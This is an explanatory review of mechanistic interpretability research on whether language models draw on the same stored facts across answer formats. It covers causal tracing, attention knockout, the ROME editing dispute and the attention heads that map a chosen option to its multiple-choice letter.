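# Do different answer formats draw on the same knowledge inside a language model? The mechanistic evidence

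## The question, the hypotheses and the tools

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Training stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a user can ask for any of them in several answer formats. An answer format is the form of a question together with the form of answer it requires. For example, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, take from Wikipedia the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. They ask for this fact with a text to complete, an open question and a multiple-choice question, and a true/false version would be easy to add.

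| Answer format | Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion (cloze) | Three ex-members of Friends Again started Love and Money with the bassist … | Bobby Paterson |
| Open question | Which bassist helped to start Love and Money? | Bobby Paterson |
| Lettered multiple choice | The same question, then: A. Bobby Paterson, B. James Grant, C. Neil Cunningham, D. Stuart Kerr | A |
| Verification question | Bobby Paterson helped to start Love and Money. True or false? | True |

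Someone who can finish the sentence can usually manage the other three, but language models often cannot. Even a small change of form may make them fail. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained models that give the right city after "The capital of X is" but fail on the same country after "- Capital of X:".

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement on a larger scale in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote items from six multiple-choice benchmarks in all four formats, with three wordings per format, and counted a format as solved when the model got at least two wordings right. GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, solved 76.7% of the items in at least one format and 12.1% in all four. It solved 62.6% of the true/false versions, 47.7% of the lettered ones, 26.6%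 of the open questions and 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank sentences. The larger GLM4-32B was more consistent, solving 89.9% in at least one format and 26.0% in all four. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency, because random guessing solves about half of the true/false items, which then count as solved in at least one format.

A language model can give an answer and then reject it when asked to verify it, or accept an answer that it would not have given. This disagreement is called the generator–validator gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) described an early test, in which a second prompt asks the model whether its own answer is correct. *RankAlign* (2025) extended the comparison from one answer to the scores of all the candidate answers.

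### What the answers alone can show

A wrong answer has at least three possible causes, all of which produce the same score of zero. The fact may be missing from the model's weights. It may be stored there, but retrieval may fail. Retrieval is the computation that brings a stored fact into the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes for a particular prompt. Or retrieval may succeed but the output mapping may fail. The output mapping is the computation that turns an answer already represented in the model into the token the format requires.

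Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't access, using only the model's answers. For each of 2,150 facts, they gave the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text and, separately, to answer a question about it. A fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks. It counts as known if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two are wordings of the direct question (who was the bassist?) and two are wordings of the reverse question (which band did Bobby Paterson help to start?).

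Of the 13 models, frontier systems such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They could not recall 25–33% of these (26–34% in the detailed results) without thinking, which is intermediate text that a model generates before it answers. Even with thinking, they could not recall 11–12%. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and nearly all the models showed a similar drop. In multiple choice, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models recognised answers that they failed to produce. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and that recall is the bottleneck.

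Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions, because passing one task out of two is easier than passing four out of four. A model that passed each task independently with a probability of 90% would score 99% on encoding and 66% on knowledge, even though the tasks were equally difficult. Real tasks about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still makes it hard to interpret the reported gap as an amount of lost facts.

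That objection doesn't apply to the comparison of directions, which uses equal numbers of direct and reverse questions, but another does. The reverse multiple-choice question about Bobby Paterson offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as answers, and it mentions that the founders had left Friends Again, so a reader who has never heard of any of these bands can rule one out. Choosing one name from four also takes far less information than producing it without options, so recognition may rest on an association too weak for recall.

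A more fundamental limit is that Calderon and colleagues define encoding by behaviour, so their "recall failures" include both facts that never reached the activations and facts that did but didn't lead to the correct answer. Distinguishing these two of the three causes requires examining the network's internal activity.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call it the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it without replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, write the step at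 layer n as follows, leaving out a rescaling:

h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

Here hₙ is the residual stream after layer n. Attn is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, which mostly copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head weights every earlier position by how well the "key" vector there matches the "query" vector at the current position, then sums the "value" vectors using those weights. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a feed-forward block that transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. MLPs are thought to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

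After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, W, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. The relevant logit is the one for the first token of "Bobby Paterson" in sentence completion and the one for "A" in lettered multiple choice.

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the final vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore examine what any single component contributed, and can remove or replace that contribution while leaving the rest of the sum alone.

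### What two formats might have in common

The model's computations for two answer formats must differ at some point. "Bobby" and "A" are different tokens, so the final vectors must differ even if everything before them was identical. The claim that two formats "use the same knowledge" is therefore too vague to test, and it helps to distinguish four things.

- The stored weights: the two formats may draw on one copy of the fact or on two.
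- The components that read those weights: the same heads and MLPs may do the retrieving, or different ones may.
- The resulting activation: both prompts may lead to a vector that represents Bobby Paterson in the same way, whatever route produced it.
- The final readout: the steps from that vector to the output token may coincide, as they largely could for a completion and an open question, or differ, as they must for a name and a letter.

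Two answer formats could use different sets of attention heads to retrieve a fact from the same MLP. They could also use separate stored copies of the fact that produce the same activation.

Shared retrieval is the hypothesis that a model retrieves a fact the same way in every answer format and differs only in how it maps the fact to an output. If so, a model that completes a sentence correctly but picks the wrong letter on the equivalent multiple-choice question has the right answer in its activations both times, but fails to map it to the right letter. Separate retrieval is the hypothesis that the model uses different components or different stored copies of the fact for different formats. This is plausible because training text contains the same facts in prose, lists and quizzes, and next-token prediction doesn't require a network to store each fact only once.

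The third hypothesis, format-dependent access, holds that the model stores a fact once but the format determines whether retrieval succeeds. The models of Jang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for it, and Calderon and colleagues favour a similar reading when they describe facts as encoded but hard to recall. Shared retrieval also assumes a single stored fact in the weights, but format-dependent access differs in holding that when a format fails, the answer never reaches the activations.

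A model need not follow one hypothesis throughout. It might use shared retrieval for famous facts and format-dependent access for obscure ones.

### When the answer is already in the prompt

Lettered multiple choice complicates this because the prompt contains the correct answer. A model can answer in two ways. It may recall "Bobby Paterson" in response to the question, find the option that matches, and output its letter. The last step, linking an option's content to its letter, is called symbol binding. Alternatively, the model may score the options by comparing how well each one fits, without recalling the answer.

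Option scoring can narrow the choices in the direct question about Love and Money without the model retrieving anything about Bobby Paterson. Two of the wrong options, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, were the band's guitarist and drummer, so a model that retrieves those two facts has only two names left. In the extreme case, a model can score the options without seeing the question. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models reached misleadingly high accuracy after researchers had removed part or all of the question.

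Lee and colleagues compared lettered multiple choice with cloze scoring, in which the prompt omits the options and researchers check which option's text the model rates as the most likely continuation. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 22 models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. HellaSwag hardly tests stored facts, but its result shows that models can do poorly in the lettered format on material they handle well with cloze scoring.

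The MMLU gap is harder to interpret. A sample item in *Models Know Models Best* asks which option best describes a renewable energy source and offers coal, oil, solar and natural gas. Without the options, "wind" is as good an answer as "solar", so the two formats pose different questions. Liu and colleagues met this problem when they built their four-format corpus, and only 30,669 of their 80,694 multiple-choice items passed a check that they could stand without their options. Researchers who compare formats without such a check will mistake some differences between questions for differences in access to knowledge.

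Answer options can also lead a model to choose a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of audio comprehension rather than stored facts, includes a summarisation item that all five tested models answered correctly in their own words. Four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option in the multiple-choice version. The opposite pattern was more common, with a model right only in multiple choice in 19% of the matched cases and right only in the open version in 6%.

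The difference between recalling an answer and scoring options matters for the three hypotheses. A model that only scores options may choose a letter without retrieving the answer, which would leave no retrieval for the formats to share. One way to check is to put the question before the options. A transformer's attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so an answer present in the activations at the end of the question cannot have come from the options.

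### The tools

Activation patching tests how an activation affects a model's output by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, say, the output of one MLP. The researcher then substitutes that output into a run on the Colosseum prompt and checks whether the model's preference moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. These two differ only in the landmark, so the patch picks out components that deal with the landmark. An English prompt paired with its Italian translation would pick out components that track the language.

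The direction of the patch matters too. Putting activations from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and putting corrupted activations into a correct run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, while if either A or B will do, breaking A alone does no harm. Researchers usually report how much of the original behaviour comes back, a share known as faithfulness:

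faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (correct − corrupted)

Each term is typically a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Logit differences are preferable to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The division is essential for comparing formats because a difference between "Rome" and "Paris" and a difference between "A" and "B" have no common scale. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a patch can also mislead, by changing the output as intended along a direction that the model does not use to represent the concept.

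Ablation tests what depends on a component by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. It is less precise than patching. A component that matters to "The Colosseum is in" may carry information about the landmark, the language, or the fact that a place name should follow, and ablation removes all of this information. If removing one attention head ruins both the completion and the lettered answer, the head may do general work that any prompt needs. A null result is no more reliable, because backup components can take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Setting an output to zero can also break the network for reasons unrelated to the question, because the rest of the network may never have received that value in training. Researchers use ablation and patching together to find circuits, which are subsets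 of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may still leave out other routes to the same output.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the correct answer, from a model's activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which the same classifier learns random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy reflects its own capacity. Failure shows little, since the information may be present in a form that a simple probe misses, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues at length. In multiple choice, the words "Bobby Paterson" are in the prompt and will leave traces in the activations whether or not the model has retrieved anything, so the probe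 has to distinguish the correct option from the others rather than just detect the name.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after layer n, computing W·hₙ, to list the tokens the model would favour if processing stopped there. For example, "Rome" may rise in the ranking in the middle layers and "A" may overtake it near the end, which would suggest that the model represents the answer before the letter. The method assumes that middle layers represent tokens as the last layer does. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens corrects for this with a translation learned for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output and tends to skip ahead to that output instead of showing the steps before it. A newer variant, the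 Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activation would alter later outputs. The plain logit lens shows only what can be decoded from an activation, and later layers may overwrite that information or leave it unused.

### What each hypothesis predicts

With these tools the three hypotheses make different predictions, at least on paper.

| | Patching the answer's activation from one format into the other | Ablating the components that retrieve the fact in one format | A probe trained in one format and tested in the other |
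|---|---|---|---|
| Shared retrieval | The second format gives the patched answer in its own form, such as a letter | The fact is lost in both formats | Finds the answer, even where the second format's output is wrong |
| Separate retrieval | Little effect, unless the two routes meet before the patched layer | The fact is lost only in the first format | Fails, unless the two routes meet |
| Format-dependent access | Repairs the second format where it had failed | The fact is lost in both formats wherever both had worked | Finds the answer where the second format succeeds, not where it fails |

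Suppose a model uses different components to retrieve Bobby Paterson for a lettered multiple-choice question and for a completion, but ends with the same vector in both cases. Patching that vector from one format to the other would work perfectly. A successful patch therefore shows that the model can use the activation in the receiving format, but not which components normally produce it there. Ablation, weight editing and measures of circuit overlap can help identify those components.

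Items that a model gets right in one format and wrong in the other are the most useful for separating shared retrieval from format-dependent access. When the model answers correctly in both formats, the two hypotheses predict the same thing in every column. Suppose the completion succeeds and the lettered question fails. If a probe finds the answer in the failing run, and a patch into a corrupted run shows that later layers can use it, the fault is in the output mapping. If the probe doesn't find the answer, retrieval probably failed, though a negative probe is weak evidence. Repairing the failing run with an activation from the successful one does not show which step failed, because the activation may carry the name "Bobby Paterson" past the broken step. An activation from a successful run about another band is a stricter test because it cannot supply the name. If it restores the right answer,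 the fact was in the weights and the prompt had failed to elicit it.

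## How a fact is recalled when a model completes a sentence

Most of what researchers know about recall inside language models comes from studying sentence completion. A typical prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "basketball". Michael Jordan is the subject, "plays the sport of" expresses the relation, and "basketball" is the attribute. Each position in the prompt can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model processes the name without access to the words that determine which fact about Jordan it needs. It has to combine the subject and the relation somewhere and bring the result to the last position, "of", where it predicts the next word.

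### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find the activations that recall depends on. They ran the model three times on each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model completed the prompt correctly and they saved all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer.
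3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The rise in the right answer's probability from the second run to the third measures how much that one activation contributes.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject of the prompt lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject (such as "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan"), brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Late layers at the last position of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is expected just before the output. The new finding was the strong effect at the subject's last token, in the middle of the network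 and several words before the answer.

MLPs accounted for most of this effect at the last subject token, where restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored a clean vector while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers now recovered almost nothing, so a clean vector for the name helps only because the middle MLPs process it. They concluded that these MLPs take in a vector identifying the subject and add what the model has memorised about that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

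Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it is good at finding components that process the name but often misses those that process "plays the sport of". It also doesn't show how the model selects one fact about Jordan from the many it has stored.

### Three steps from name to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the selection problem in GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of layers, a method they call attention knockout. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest reductions in earlier layers.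 The last position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

By then the subject's vector has changed a great deal. When Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-J's vector for the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". To measure this enrichment, they calculated what share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens for each subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the early MLPs' output at the last subject token cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

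On this account, recall takes three steps. Early MLPs add many associated attributes to the subject's vector, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads there use it to extract the right attribute from the subject. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever an attention layer's output at the last position, projected onto the vocabulary, had the model's final answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In these extractions, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not simply copying a ready answer.

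Attention heads appear to store part of the knowledge themselves, as well as moving what the MLPs store. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's own weights mapped a token of the subject to the attribute. The account also does not cover every prompt, since no attention layer had the answer as its top token for almost a third of them.

### One athlete through the layers

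*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied one kind of fact in much more detail. The team gave Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with a worked example about golf. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

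When the model recalls Michael Jordan's sport, attention heads in layers 0 and 1 first bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", because neither word alone identifies the player. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then convert the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. In the middle and later layers, a few heads, most importantly head 20 in layer 16, attend from "of" back to "Jordan" and write the sport directly into the output.

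In the second post of the Google DeepMind series, the team tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. When they replaced everything after the athlete's vector at layer 16 with a linear classifier built from that one head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The same classifier was about 90% accurate on the vectors at layer 6. Removing all the text before the name made little difference, and neither did replacing attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. With both changes, accuracy was still 94%, or 85% if the lookup stopped at layer 6. Choosing among three sports is much easier than choosing a word from the whole vocabulary, but guessing would give only about 33%.

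If the lookup at "Jordan" barely depends on the words before the name, and cannot depend on those after it, then "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" should trigger much the same lookup whether or not a list of options follows. Different answer formats would then share the first step of recall almost automatically. But Nanda and colleagues also found that distant text somewhat affects the early layers. When they cut the context to the last few tokens, the early activations stayed similar to the originals, with cosine similarities above 0.9 but often below 0.95. An instruction at the top of the prompt to answer with a letter could therefore affect the lookup somewhat.

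The project did not achieve its main aim, which was to explain how individual neurons perform the lookup. The simplest hypothesis was that certain neurons detect "Michael" plus "Jordan" and directly output everything the model has stored about him. The same neurons should then matter for every fact about Jordan, but when the team patched neurons one at a time, they found little correlation between the neurons' effects on different facts. They also found that the MLPs depend on one another's outputs, which a single-step lookup would not require.

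The evidence went against a second hypothesis, that the first MLPs give each name an arbitrary, distinctive code, which later MLPs look up. The sport was already becoming easier to read in the layers that were supposed to produce the codes, and familiar names produced larger MLP outputs than unfamiliar ones as early as layers 1 and 2. The team thinks there may be no neater explanation. Learning that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help with learning that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no general rule to learn, and training can spread the associations over the weights in any way that works. They recommend studying the vector that the lookup produces and treating the lookup as a black box. So researchers don't have a list of the neurons that hold Jordan's sport that they could use to check whether a multiple-choice question uses the same ones.

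### Partial contributions that add up

The extraction step has several parts. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) also studied Pythia 2.8B. They applied the logit lens to each component's output to see which tokens it made more likely, and they split each attention head's contribution by the tokens the head attended to. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position.

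| Component | What it draws on | What it promotes after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The name | Attributes of Jordan, such as "basketball" |
| Relation heads | "plays the sport of" | Many sports, with no preference for Jordan's |
| Mixed heads | Both | "basketball" above all, and other sports |
| MLPs | Probably the relation | Many sports |

"Basketball" scores highest because it is the only word that is both an attribute of Jordan and a sport, and each of these raises its score. No single component has to produce the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracting 1.5, so that only multiples of 6 score above zero.

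The subject heads extract attributes even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. A head that extracts "basketball" from Jordan's name still does so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where the relation heads must outweigh it by promoting countries. The relation heads do not depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the top few heads' outputs with those from other prompts, average performance did not fall. The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens, but its main finding suggests that formats could disagree even when the fact is stored and the output mapping works. The name's contribution should be much the same in every format, while the relation's contribution depends on how the prompt expresses it. If "Which sport does he play?" promotes sports less strongly than "plays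 the sport of", a weakly stored attribute might be the top answer to one prompt but not the other, though Chughtai and colleagues did not test this.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for all the components that work together to recall a fact, whereas earlier work had mostly treated the parts of a model that store knowledge, such as "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs, in isolation. They removed the connections between components one by one, mainly in two versions of GPT-2, and kept those whose removal made the right answer noticeably less likely. For "The official language of France is", the resulting circuit in GPT-2 Medium includes a relation head that promotes "language" and another head that attends to "France" and already has "French" in its output. The MLP in layer 17 combines their outputs, and "French" becomes the top token.

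Across 14 kinds of knowledge, circuits with less than 10% of the model's connections put the right answer in the top ten for 73% of the facts used to find them, compared with 98% for the whole model. On new facts, the circuits scored 47%, slightly better than the whole model's 44%, and random circuits of the same size scored zero. Results on new facts varied widely between kinds of knowledge: the circuit's score was 13% for the colours of fruit, down from the whole model's 93%, but 75% for the languages of countries, up from 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network had been adding noise. The languages circuit may also simply promote languages in general, which would often put the right one in the top ten.

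Two of their other observations bear more directly on answer formats. On "The official currency of Malaysia is called", the model had both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" in its activations, but an attention head moved the wrong one to the end. Adding a worked example to a prompt brought new attention heads into the circuit. On a task about people's occupations, ablating these heads lowered the score from 35.2 to 23.3, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 31.6. The components used for recall can therefore change with the form of the prompt, even when the task is still sentence completion.

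### The dispute over tracing and editing

If the middle MLPs store facts, then changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. They treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is a vector that identifies the subject, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To give Michael Jordan a new sport, they first search for a value v\* that makes the model output it, and then replace W with

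Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is Jordan's key, and C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Using C in the update disturbs other associations as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. On 10,000 test facts, ROME produced the desired answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

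In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect. Across facts, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

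The last figure overstates the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more variation unexplained, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

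Hase and colleagues still see value in tracing. In their view, it shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing weights can override that information, and these need not be the same place. Yao and colleagues observed such an override. After a ROME edit to make "Intel" the answer to a question about a controller, an attention head that used to carry "controller" to the last position carried "Intel" instead. The edited model also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server. In a comment on *Fact Finding*, Nanda describes ROME as adding a louder fact that drowns out the old one.

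The same caution applies to experiments that edit a fact in one format and test it in another. If the new answer appears in both, the model's processing in both formats passes through the edited layer or depends on its output. The model may still have retrieved the original fact from a different place for each format.

### Newer models and changes during training

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze Merkel's vector at successive layers to find the point after which it needed no more processing. That point was, on average, around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

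They then searched for the layers the model needed. They passed Merkel's vector through a chosen few and gave the others activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the other layers. The shortest sequences they found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vector. Of these, 33% in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. An edit may therefore succeed by changing any step that recall needs, wherever the fact is stored. When Hochman and colleagues let the search run deeper into the network, they found a second sequence of layers that also produced the answer for about 80% of facts. It is unclear whether the models ever use this second sequence normally, since the experiments forced them to use it.

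This redundancy makes format comparisons harder to interpret. Two formats could rely on different layers because they use separate copies of a fact, or because one of them uses a backup route. Patching results can also be ambiguous. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the finished vector for the subject, from the layer where processing ended, the model failed to give the answer in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen, because later tokens also needed the subject's vectors from earlier layers. A patch that moves a single vector between formats could fail for the same reason, even if both formats retrieve the fact identically.

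The balance between MLPs and attention also varies between model families. In every language model it tested, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites as Meng and colleagues, early layers at the subject and later layers at the end of the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but found that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention. Hochman and colleagues treated each layer as a unit, so their results on Qwen cannot show whether recall there depends more on MLPs or attention.

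*Too Late to Recall* also examines LLaVA models, which developers build by training a language model to accept images. When these models had to recall facts about something in a picture, only the later site contributed, and not the early MLPs that the underlying language model uses for a written name. A picture differs from a name far more than one answer format differs from another, and the training may also have altered the language model. Still, the result shows how a model can fail to recall a stored fact when the subject arrives in a form that the early layers do not process in time.

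Recall also changes as a model learns. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model. They traced which components contributed to each token and sorted them by how specialised they were. The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads specific to individual answers increased from 11 to 99, but the heads in this group changed during training, and the last snapshot and the finished model shared only about 20% of them. This low overlap is less striking given that the last snapshot comes from 838 billion training tokens and the finished model from more than 2,700 billion.

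The MLPs looked much steadier, although this may be partly because of the method. OLMo-7B has only 32 of them, each containing thousands of neurons, so the method could miss changes inside one. The model reached 80% accuracy after about 104 billion training tokens when the answer was a place or another category such as a language or sport, but only after about 293 billion when it was a person's name. A difference between the heads that two formats use may therefore be specific to one stage of training, especially for facts the model is still learning.

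### One format and one token

All these studies used short prompts that end just before the answer, and nearly all judged the model on a single token. Hochman and colleagues selected facts with one-token answers, and Geva and colleagues accepted the first token of a longer answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Hakimi and colleagues followed the question "Who is the CEO of Ubisoft?" with "Their name is", so the model was still completing a sentence. These studies don't show how a model recalls a fact for a true/false judgement, or how it retains the fact while writing a long answer.

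Most of the studies also kept only facts that the model completed correctly. That makes sense for studying how recall works, but it leaves out facts that the model gets wrong when completing a sentence but right in another format.

Another drawback of completion is that it hardly separates retrieval from output mapping. The heads that extract Jordan's sport in Pythia directly raise the logit of "basketball", which is the required output. If the prompt listed baseball as A and basketball as B, the same heads would promote "basketball" when the correct token is "B". The model would need symbol binding or some other way to get from "basketball" to "B".

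## How a model turns its chosen option into a letter

A model can have some of the knowledge needed to choose "basketball" and still fail to answer "B". In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on MMLU, scoring the answers once by letter and once by the text of the options. The model with 7 billion parameters got 26% by letter, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 32% by text. The model with 70 billion parameters got 68% by letter and 65% by text.

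They also tested this skill on questions that need no knowledge. Each question gave a word and asked which of four options corresponded to it, with the word itself among the options. Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones had about the same prediction error as a model that always gives A, B, C and D equal probability, so they had learned to answer with one of the four letters but not how to pick the right one.

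### The heads that look up the letter

Lieberum and colleagues then examined the largest model, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, on six MMLU topics that it handled well. Their prompts ended in "Answer: (", so the next token had to be a letter. At this last position, they measured how much each head and MLP directly added to the right letter's logit relative to the average of the four letters, so a component that raised all four equally scored zero. Of the 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When the team ran the model on one question but replaced these 45 components' activations with those from another question, the model mostly answered with the other question's letter.

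The heads fell roughly into four groups, according to where they attended from the last token.

| Group | Where the heads attend | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter heads | The letter of the correct option | Raise that letter's logit |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally | Unclear |
| Single letter heads | Mostly one fixed letter, whatever the answer | Cannot choose alone, but might in combination |
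| Amplification heads | The last few tokens | Strengthen information that is already there |

The correct letter heads attend to the letter, not to the text of the option. Each letter comes before its option, so the vector at "B" contains nothing about the text of option B. The information about which option is right must therefore come from somewhere else.

Lieberum and colleagues traced much of this process to heads they call content gatherers, above all head 18 in layer 24. These attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text and copy information from there. Correct letter heads in later layers, such as head 62 in layer 40, use this information in their queries to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. The vector at the letter must also carry the letter's identity in a form that these heads can copy, and many MLPs at the letter positions, mostly after layer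 15, contribute to this.

### A code with three dimensions

A letter's vector could still give away the answer by elimination. The vector at "C" can record whether option A or B was right, and the correct letter is always the last one with no correct option before it. To see whether the correct letter heads rely on this, Lieberum and colleagues looked at how each head matches its query q at the last token with the key k at each letter. They split both vectors into an average over 1,024 prompts, written q̄ and k̄, and a deviation δ from that average:

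q·k = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, and of the other two, only the fourth favoured the right letter. If the letters' vectors marked the correct answer, the third term would have favoured it too, because the average query could pick up the mark. The last token therefore supplies the information about which option is right, and the keys distinguish the letters. The model may still use elimination elsewhere, and Lieberum and colleagues think head 45 in layer 30 could be using some version of it.

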